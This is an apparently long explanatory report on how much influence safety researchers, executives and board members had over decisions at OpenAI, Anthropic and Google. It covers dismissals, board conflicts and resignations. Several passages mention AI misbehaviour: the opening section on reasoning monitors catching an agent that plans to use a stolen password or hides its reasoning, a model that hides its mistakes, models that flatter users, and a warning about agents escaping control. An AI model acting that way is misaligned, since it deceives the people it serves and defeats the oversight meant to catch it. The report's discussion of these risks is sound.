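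Korbak and Balesni also worked on "monitorability". Current AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check this text for signs of trouble. For example, an agent might write that it plans to use a stolen password, and a monitor could stop it. This protection disappears if a new kind of model does more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

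OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not say what they were. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach.

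Korbak, Wang and Balesni had sent their own version, the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published it the day before. They wrote it after losing their jobs, so it cannot be why they were dismissed. In it, they say they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required.

Each of them described a different accusation. Korbak said on X that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety was at the meeting where Korbak learned that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge.

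Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she later opened a sensitive email by accident, because her inbox did not separate the executive's messages from her own, and told the executive within minutes. This is the easiest part of the dispute to settle, because the executive and the IT department's records could confirm or refute most of it.

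Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he had discussed this with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing any material. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Two weeks later, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, used disappearing messages on Signal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three deny sharing any confidential information outside OpenAI.

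Disappearing messages, which delete themselves after a set time, show only that there is no record. Plenty of people who work on security use them by habit, though an investigator would understandably find them suspicious. Contact with Redwood was not in itself improper. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had provided information about the breach to both METR and Redwood, and raised concerns that the company had limited the independent audit. But informal chats on a private phone differ from an official audit, and OpenAI may have had a rule against them.

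The company also had reasons to be nervous. An article in The Information on 1 September had described a secret technique behind its Astra model, and police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The three say they were not the source of the article, and that it harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. A company in that position would probably enforce its rules more strictly than it had a few months earlier, which could explain why the researchers thought their conduct was normal while their employer saw it as a breach of trust.

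The public evidence is not enough to tell which side is right. OpenAI may have proof but be unable to publish it without revealing more secrets or exposing itself to a lawsuit. But it has made a serious charge without giving a specific example, while the researchers have given details that the company could contradict. The researchers' explanation of OpenAI's motive is weaker, because they can know what they were told but can only infer that the company wanted to protect its corporate interests.

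### Rules for talking to outsiders

Aschenbrenner and Balesni, dismissed more than two years apart, offer much the same defence. Each says he took out the sensitive parts before showing his work to outsiders, and that this was normal at the time. In both cases the employee decided what was sensitive and the company later disagreed. OpenAI could prevent such disputes by naming a reviewer who must approve or reject such material within, say, two working days. A researcher with written approval would be safe from a later accusation of leaking, and the company would know what had been shared outside it.

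In their letter, the three similarly urged OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also asked it to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. OpenAI's leaders do not dispute the danger. Korbak and colleagues quote the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying publicly that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

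Their most urgent request was that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. They feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI did not drop METR, and in November it named METR as one of four groups when it announced the first of these assessments. The letter may have made it more awkward for OpenAI to back out, but Altman had already made the commitment on 12 September. The company has not reversed the dismissals.

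Wang thinks colleagues will conclude that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". Some evidence suggests the culture was open before October. The three themselves wrote that staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the summer's petition for a way to slow AI development. Robinson's critical essay appeared two days after news of the dismissals, but he had already resigned. Neither the petition nor the essay shows what employees are now willing to do.

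The dismissals could frighten people even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Suppose a researcher wants to ask someone at METR whether a strange test result looks familiar. She could ask without worrying if she knew that the three had handed over model designs, but if she knows only that they lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, the safest choice is not to ask. According to Constantin, the House Democrats have asked Altman what the three shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence, and requested answers by 13 November. They also want a promise that OpenAI will not fire people for sharing safety information.

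## Did executives and board members have more influence?

Most of the people described so far had to persuade someone above them, so their complaints might show only that junior staff rarely get their way. But several people with much more authority also tried to change OpenAI's course. Dario Amodei led its research, Ilya Sutskever was both chief scientist and a director, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on a board that could dismiss the chief executive. They could do things that Kokotajlo and Saunders could not, such as setting conditions for a huge investment or removing Altman, but neither the conditions nor the removal lasted.

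### Dario Amodei and the Microsoft deal

In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating its first big investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted by thezvi. Amodei ranked the "merge-and-assist" clause of OpenAI's charter first. The clause said OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. This was meant to avoid a race at the very end, when each company would be most tempted to skip tests.

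Altman agreed to keep the clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. The charter still contained the promise, but OpenAI could no longer be sure of keeping it. If OpenAI's directors wanted to merge with a more careful rival that was a year ahead, Microsoft, which had paid for a share of OpenAI's commercial success, could refuse.

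"Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. That figure seems too high, since OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging with it, but he had lost a large part of his first demand. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei had found it in the text, and Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman told the magazine he doesn't remember this. Altman may well have been unaware of a late change to a long contract, but if so, nobody had protected the condition he had agreed to.

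Relations got worse. According to Amodei's notes, at a meeting some months later Altman told him and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said anything. But Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

Sutskever's October 2025 deposition gives that charge some support. He said Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever didn't know the exact terms but thought they were unfair, and he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. So Amodei was asking for power as well as safety conditions. The two are hard to separate, because someone who has just seen a written condition fail has good reason to want control over the people who carry it out.

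Amodei, his sister and several colleagues left in 2020 and founded Anthropic. His public explanation is milder than his notes. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had their own vision of how to develop AI, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He denied that they had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they opposed selling AI products. He had helped to build and commercialise GPT-3 himself.

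The interview and the notes are compatible. Amodei stayed for about a year and a half after he found the provision, so it can't have been an immediate reason to quit, but it could have helped persuade him that arguing was useless. He had also written in his private notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," but by 2024 he was running a competitor and may have preferred not to reopen a personal quarrel in public.

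### What the directors did not know

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than any executive. Its directors were supposed to serve the charitable mission rather than the investors, and they could dismiss Altman. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure. According to The Mendocino Voice, she added that it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

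Toner testified that executives and board members often did not have more influence. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage that she found out about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him.

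Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such tie and gave much the same account. In Altman's defence, OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular, but directors could not ask whether anyone had tested it if they did not know it existed.

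Altman's failure to mention the India test was more serious, because the test involved a missed safety review. Another dispute concerned the alleged release of GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman and Jason Kwon, the company's lawyer at the time, had told her different things about the model's safety process. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review board.

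If her account is right, the model got its review because an executive checked what she had been told. This is a small but fairly clear example of actual influence, and a junior tester would have found it much harder to ring the general counsel and then overrule what the chief executive had said. Sutskever had included the episode in his case against Altman, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

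The quarrel became personal in October 2023, when Toner co-published a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she said on a podcast the following year that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. At the trial, she gave the example of Altman telling Sutskever that another director wanted her to resign, which that director said she had never said, according to Field and Lopatto (2026). Sutskever also disliked the paper. He thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point supported asking her to leave.

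Altman rejected the accusations when he testified on 12 May. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, and he blamed the dispute on "misunderstandings", ABC7 News reports. Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. The directors had also complained that he was not open about his interest in OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young companies. He said he had held a formal role in the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it.

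Four senior colleagues made similar complaints under oath, which is strong evidence that Altman was hard to oversee. It is weaker evidence that he meant to deceive them, since people who compared notes in 2023 may have come to read ambiguous events in the same way. KTVU reports that the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't help to settle whether Altman meant to deceive his colleagues.

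### The five days in November 2023

For at least a year, Sutskever had considered removing Altman but thought it impossible while most directors were obviously friendly with him. That changed in 2023, when several directors left. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

Sutskever began talking to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo alleging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he felt Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

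On Friday 17 November the four of them voted to dismiss Altman. They needed all four votes for a majority of the six-member board, so they could not have removed the chief executive without Sutskever. His part therefore meets the strict test for realised influence, and nobody else concerned with safety at OpenAI had changed a bigger decision.

But the secrecy had left the directors badly prepared. Toner acknowledged under questioning that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He warned them that announcing his firing in a blog post would cause chaos. Sutskever later agreed that the board had rushed the process, and blamed its inexperience.

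He also had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire them, so they could leave together on Monday and carry on with much the same work. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares, which would have been worth little if the company collapsed.

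The case against Altman was fragile. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, yet she wanted Altman back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She testified that her problem with him was not safety but "Sam creating chaos", as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. The directors had taken her complaints as support for removing him, but she mainly wanted him to manage better. She also thought the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

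The directors briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever was very unhappy about it, and the talks ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

They disagreed about more than the merger. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would betray the mission. Toner answered that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She had a point on a strict reading of the charter, since OpenAI had promised to help humanity whether or not the company survived. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think this was such a case.

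A board can hold out against a staff revolt as long as all its members are willing to lose the company. If the staff know that one member isn't, they can wait for the board to give in. Sutskever signed the employees' letter, said he regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to reinstate Altman, who returned after five days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

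### Sutskever after the vote

Sutskever lost his board seat too. He remained chief scientist and co-head of the Superalignment team, but Vox reported in May 2024, the month he resigned, that he had not been seen at the office for about six months and had been leading the team remotely. Most of Kahn's sources dated the team's worst compute shortages to the same period.

Sutskever had more formal power than any other safety leader at OpenAI, and he lost most of his influence by using it. It is not clear how much OpenAI shut him out and how much he stayed away. He said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and he then founded Safe Superintelligence.

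Years before his 2023 dismissal, Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three confirmed this to the New Yorker, though Brockman called it informal. Sutskever could not rely on the promise in 2023 because Brockman sided with Altman and quit in protest at the dismissal.

Sutskever is more believable than most former colleagues in one respect, because he stood to lose a lot of money if his testimony damaged OpenAI. He told the court that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion. But he had taken much of the memo on trust from Murati and had not spoken to several of the people it named. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

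The new directors hired a law firm to investigate the dismissal, which could have settled some of these questions, but OpenAI published no full report. Altman told the New Yorker he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Thezvi concludes that the investigation was "mostly fake". That is probably too strong, as Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors in charge. But without a report, employees could not learn whether the board's original complaints were accurate, and future directors with similar worries have no findings to consult.

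### Johannes Heidecke and the merger of safety into research

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. His work included alignment and testing for dangerous abilities, according to Stan. In July 2026 he told staff that he was leaving, after OpenAI reorganised its safety and research teams.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo seen by WIRED's Zeff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who took a new post as vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Chen said publicly that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models,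 products and launches.

A spokesperson added that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and that good research decisions require understanding the safety implications, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's. The argument is reasonable, because safety staff who first see a model a week before launch can do little except ask for a delay, whereas someone who joins the project six months earlier might get the researchers to change how they train it.

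This arrangement is risky because one person now has to answer for both research progress and safety. Suppose Jain wants a month to fix a model that hides its mistakes, and the research team wants to use the same chips to train the next one. Glaese can settle the matter before Chen or Altman hears about it. This is quicker, and perhaps better, than an argument between two departments if she cares a lot about safety. But if she is under pressure to deliver the next model, the people above her may never learn that anyone objected.

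Heidecke has not publicly blamed the merger for his departure, and Zeff's report gives no reason from him. He might have disagreed with the merger, lost a job he wanted or had enough after five years. The timing alone doesn't justify treating his departure as evidence against OpenAI. Jain was also in charge of safety two months later when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts against the most pessimistic reading.

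Even so, several other senior people left too. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had told colleagues earlier the same week that he would leave after nine years of safety research. He had led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI dissolved it in February, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. OpenAI has rarely given a new head of safety enough time to learn whom to call and which promises people have made.

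### Why a vote was not enough

Rank brought influence at OpenAI. Altman had to answer Amodei's demands, and Murati could send a model back for review. But Altman and his allies also controlled information, had the loyalty of most of the staff, and could raise the money. A title or a board seat did not provide those advantages.

Control of information could weaken even a formal vote. When OpenAI created its for-profit company, Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record that he voted against it. According to the New Yorker, a lawyer for the board said his dissent might be a reason to investigate further, and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. If he did vote no, his vote didn't stop the deal, and a regulator reading the minutes would not have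 learned of his dissent.

Executives can also suggest that safety teams support a plan they haven't approved. In February 2024 many employees learned from a newspaper that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike urged him in writing not to suggest falsely that they had approved the venture.

Staff, by contrast, could change decisions when they acted together. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed a plan to raise money by making national governments compete to fund it. They dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, then an adviser on policy and ethics, thought Altman had always given more weight to the fear of losing staff than to the risk of provoking a war between great powers. Brockman says he was never serious about the plan.

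In both cases the employees who threatened to leave got what they wanted, first against the executives and then, in November 2023, against the board. By Kokotajlo's account, the safety researchers who left in 2024 went one at a time, mostly after they had given up. A company can replace one researcher in a few months. OpenAI might have taken them more seriously if 15 had offered to stay only if the Superalignment team got its compute.

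Money helped Altman most because OpenAI's leaders believed they needed it. Altman testified that by 2023 it was clear that OpenAI would need far more compute, and that it has now raised about $175 billion. Investors who provide large sums can set terms, as Microsoft did with its veto on mergers. During the crisis Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reassured customers that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that it supplied OpenAI's computing power and sold products built on the company's models. Nadella denies that he demanded Altman's return, but he had little need to, because his job offers gave OpenAI's staff the option to leave.

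Zilis found his remark "terrifying" because she and her fellow directors had fought to keep OpenAI independent. The board has since become more closely tied to the business. A reorganisation in October 2025 left the nonprofit with 26% of the for-profit company, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to oversee.

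## What do people who left Anthropic and Google report?

Nearly every complaint so far concerns OpenAI. If its leaders caused these problems, people who left a company founded by their critics should report something different. Anthropic is a good test because Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders argued with OpenAI's leaders for years before starting it. The two best-known people to leave it, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, describe a company unlike OpenAI. Neither is known for complaining that Anthropic refused them chips or broke promises, but both wrote about pressure.

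### Why the founders wanted to be at the frontier

Anthropic's founders assumed that somebody would build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company did. They thought it better for a careful company to be among the leaders than to leave the work to careless ones. A careful company with one of the best models could study dangers that appear only in such models. It could also show that precautions don't ruin a business, which would make it harder for rivals to justify going without them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

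Many people who worried about AI accepted the argument, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, recommended that engineers apply to Anthropic. The company still describes itself in these terms. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic announced steps to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict.

If the founders were right, safety staff should have more influence at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because they don't have to convince the executives that the danger is real. But the founders' argument also limits what safety staff can get. Suppose Priya, the tester who wanted two weeks to build a filter, works at such a company. Her executives will probably give her the two weeks, since a short delay would barely set the company back and would set a good example. Then she finds a problem that would take a year to solve. The executives may fully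 agree with her memo and still refuse, because after a year the company would no longer be at the frontier and its rivals would have little reason to copy it.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic used to have a rule for the second situation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards a model needed at each level of dangerous ability. The company promised to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes this commitment as "unilateral", meaning that it applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports.

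The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. This repeats the founding argument, which may be correct but depends on a comparison that nobody can measure.

Suppose Anthropic's leaders put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if every company races and 4% if they all slow down. If Anthropic alone stops, they think the chance rises to 12%, because a careless company will then build the most powerful AI first. They should then want a joint slowdown but refuse to stop alone. But if they put the risk of stopping alone at 8%, they should stop whatever the others do. Leaders whose company makes money by continuing have an obvious reason to believe the higher figure.

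Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, which raises the question of what had changed since then. The company may have hoped at the time that others would make similar promises. OpenAI did publish its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, which may be an example of the standard-setting Anthropic's founders wanted. A promise to stop may also have been easier to make while the dangerous models were years away.

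The old promise was the closest Anthropic's staff came to having the power to stop development. A researcher who could show that the safeguards were inadequate could have quoted the policy to her executives. They would then have had to fix the safeguards, stop, or break their word in front of their employees. Now she has to persuade them that stopping is worth losing their competitive position. OpenAI's testers lost similar leverage in 2025, when the company stopped requiring most of the fine-tuning tests that Steven Adler had called for.

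Coxon did not mention the change in his resignation thread. He joined Anthropic about three months after it dropped the promise, so he could not compare the company before and after. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, came closer to the subject in September, when he explained why companies keep building AI that they fear. According to Nolan, Marks gave two reasons, commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic had given only the second reason when it dropped the promise.

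### Mrinank Sharma's letter

The best-known passages of Sharma's resignation letter are about values in general. They give no evidence that his resignation was connected to Anthropic's policy change, which happened the same month.

Sharma had worked at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* lists some of the work Sharma described: studying why AI models flatter their users, developing defences against people using AI for bioterrorism, and writing one of the first safety cases for an AI system. Judging by this work, Anthropic doesn't seem to have kept him from doing his job.

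The letter was two pages long, with footnotes (Tech Brew, *One exit after another*, 2026), and in it Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". His main claim about Anthropic was that people there struggle to act on their values. He had noticed the same difficulty many times, in himself and in society as well as at the company, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Gizmodo).

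Sharma did not say there who applied the pressure, what they wanted, or whether anyone gave in to it. He might have meant that Anthropic released a model before his team had finished testing the safeguards, which would be a serious charge against the company. He could equally have meant that he and his colleagues were too busy with routine work to get to the questions they cared about most, which happens in many workplaces. He also included himself, which makes the passage sound more like a confession than an accusation.

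Anthropic had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment when the article appeared, and a claim this general would have been hard to rebut. News reports tried to supply the missing context by covering that week's other departures. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* discussed Sharma alongside Zoë Hitzig, who had just left OpenAI over advertising, and asked whether commercial pressure was starting to outweigh safety. CNN (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. That may well be the pressure Sharma had in mind, but he didn't say so. He had led a safety team for about a year and must have known of specific decisions, but unfortunately he described none.

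### Jacob Coxon's comparison

Coxon spent three years in pretraining, nearly all of it at OpenAI. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Queally (2026). He found its safety work earnest, but he stopped believing that any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

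In his resignation thread, which Queally reproduces, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports from a WIRED interview that colleagues had described the next year or two to him as "crunch time for humanity".

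The part about OpenAI is plausible. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, about half of its AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, and those who stayed were probably less worried on average than those who left. But the day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that Pachocki expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Coxon's account of Anthropic is based on only four months there, but several colleagues who knew the company much better soon confirmed much of it.

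He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", but told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. These statements are consistent if he thinks taking part in the race is irresponsible, however carefully a company behaves. He expects companies to become less careful later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in overseeing the models.

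He also thought that staff at Anthropic were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this paranoia helped them justify pressing on. This would matter a great deal in the example with the percentages, because if people at Anthropic overestimate how reckless their competitors are, they will also overestimate the danger of stopping alone.

Coxon's deeper objection is about who should decide. He called it a "hubristic gamble" to start the final stage of the race from "a private company's Slack", its internal chat program. Giving safety staff more power would not answer this objection. If Anthropic let Priya veto any launch, one private company would still be deciding for everyone. Leike and Saunders wanted OpenAI to listen to people like them, whereas Coxon wanted an agreement between companies, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

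### Colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He said the risk from present models was low, but he worried about AI that improves itself until it is far more capable than people. He said such AI was coming faster than Anthropic had expected.

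Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so he is more pessimistic than the comparison suggests. The Next Web rightly adds that such numbers are not measurements and that many serious researchers put the chance far lower.

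Marks, writing for himself rather than for the company, went further, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

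Others besides these three seem to have agreed. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on an internal group chat. One employee said there that Coxon had only said in public what they had all been saying already, and another was glad that he had.

These posts are unusual evidence because the people who wrote them still worked at Anthropic and had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing it. The posts counter the suspicion that Coxon was bitter or had misunderstood his colleagues. They also suggest that safety staff at Anthropic can publicly criticise the state of its research, a freedom that the people OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later may not have had.

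They are much less informative about influence. Hubinger did not say that he had asked the company to wait until it had a plan, nor did he say how its leaders would have answered. He may think that continuing is right in the circumstances, in which case he has no unmet request to report. An outsider can find that view harder to accept than indifference. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation.

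### What Anthropic said

Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters, and The Next Web noted that the company had issued no response to the resignation. But on 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay on his personal website asking AI companies to slow down. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that large groups of AI agents outside anyone's control might take over the internet within six months.

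Amodei had already joined the employees who signed the July petition for a way to pace AI development, and he had long supported mandatory government vetting of the most capable models before release, so the essay was not simply an answer to Coxon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had complained that politics moves far too slowly for AI, comparing it to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello.

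Amodei's September appeal fits the February policy change quite well. In both cases, Anthropic would slow down with others but would not promise to do so alone. Amodei and Coxon agreed on the main point but differed over what to do until the others joined in, so Coxon left the industry while Amodei stayed in the race.

### Google's older cases and its newer ones

Google's first well-known dispute of this kind was about published research and came two years before ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the company's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they pick up from their training text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted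 her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached the internal reviewers too late. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had used a program to search her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of its systems.

Both women studied how existing systems affect people rather than the danger of losing control of future ones, so their research had little in common with Leike's or Coxon's. But their disputes with Google resemble the later ones at OpenAI. Google reviewed a paper more strictly than its author thought fair, and another researcher then lost her job over the handling of confidential material. Google had no rival chatbot to race against in 2020, so competition can hardly explain the case. It seems to have been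 about control over what was published under the company's name.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg recalls that Hinton had once thought human-level AI was decades away but no longer did. Hinton said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly, and he did not claim that anyone had ignored his advice. He described a limit on what a famous employee could comfortably say, much as Miles Brundage did when he left OpenAI.

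Few people who left Google DeepMind more recently have described how much say its safety staff have over compute or releases. The main exception is Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who tried to stop a contract with the Pentagon and resigned in June 2026 when he failed. His essay is good evidence that a researcher could object to a major decision there without changing it. But a military contract raises political and commercial questions that a model release usually does not, so the safety team might have more influence on safety questions.

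Current employees have also spoken up. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI could wipe out humanity, and about a dozen staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google described private dinners and encrypted chats about the risks. According to Egypt Independent, these conversations led to efforts that included urging senior executives to pause development. None of this shows whether Google's safety researchers have more or less influence than OpenAI's.

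### Are the leaders indifferent, or caught in a race?

These explanations imply different behavior from leaders. Leaders who don't care about a danger will refuse even easy precautions, as well as burdensome ones, and will oppose laws requiring either. Leaders who care but fear their rivals will agree to easy precautions, refuse any that would make them lose their lead, and support rules that apply equally to everyone.

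Anthropic's leaders mostly fit the second description. Coxon saw no one cutting corners, the senior staff are reportedly the most worried, and Amodei has asked for regulation that would apply to his own company. The Next Web concluded that Coxon's resignation had exposed a trap rather than hypocrisy. That seems about right, though Anthropic helped build the trap by becoming one of the leading companies, which gave OpenAI and Google another competitor to fear.

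The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. The Superalignment team's 20% was expensive, so a leader who cared about safety might still have withheld it in a race. Better monitoring during tests was presumably much cheaper, but executives put that off too because of the launch schedule. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, which would have bound its rivals as well. A week before Coxon resigned, Altman blamed some of the public's unease about AI on the industry's failure to explain the benefits. He may have been right about the public, but Hubinger would not have said this.

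Commercial motives could play a part under either explanation. According to Nolan, Anthropic was hoping for a stock-market value of nearly $2 trillion when Coxon left. A long pause would have put that at risk whatever China or OpenAI did. An executive may sincerely believe that only the race prevents him from stopping and still be glad of the money, and he may not know which matters more to him.

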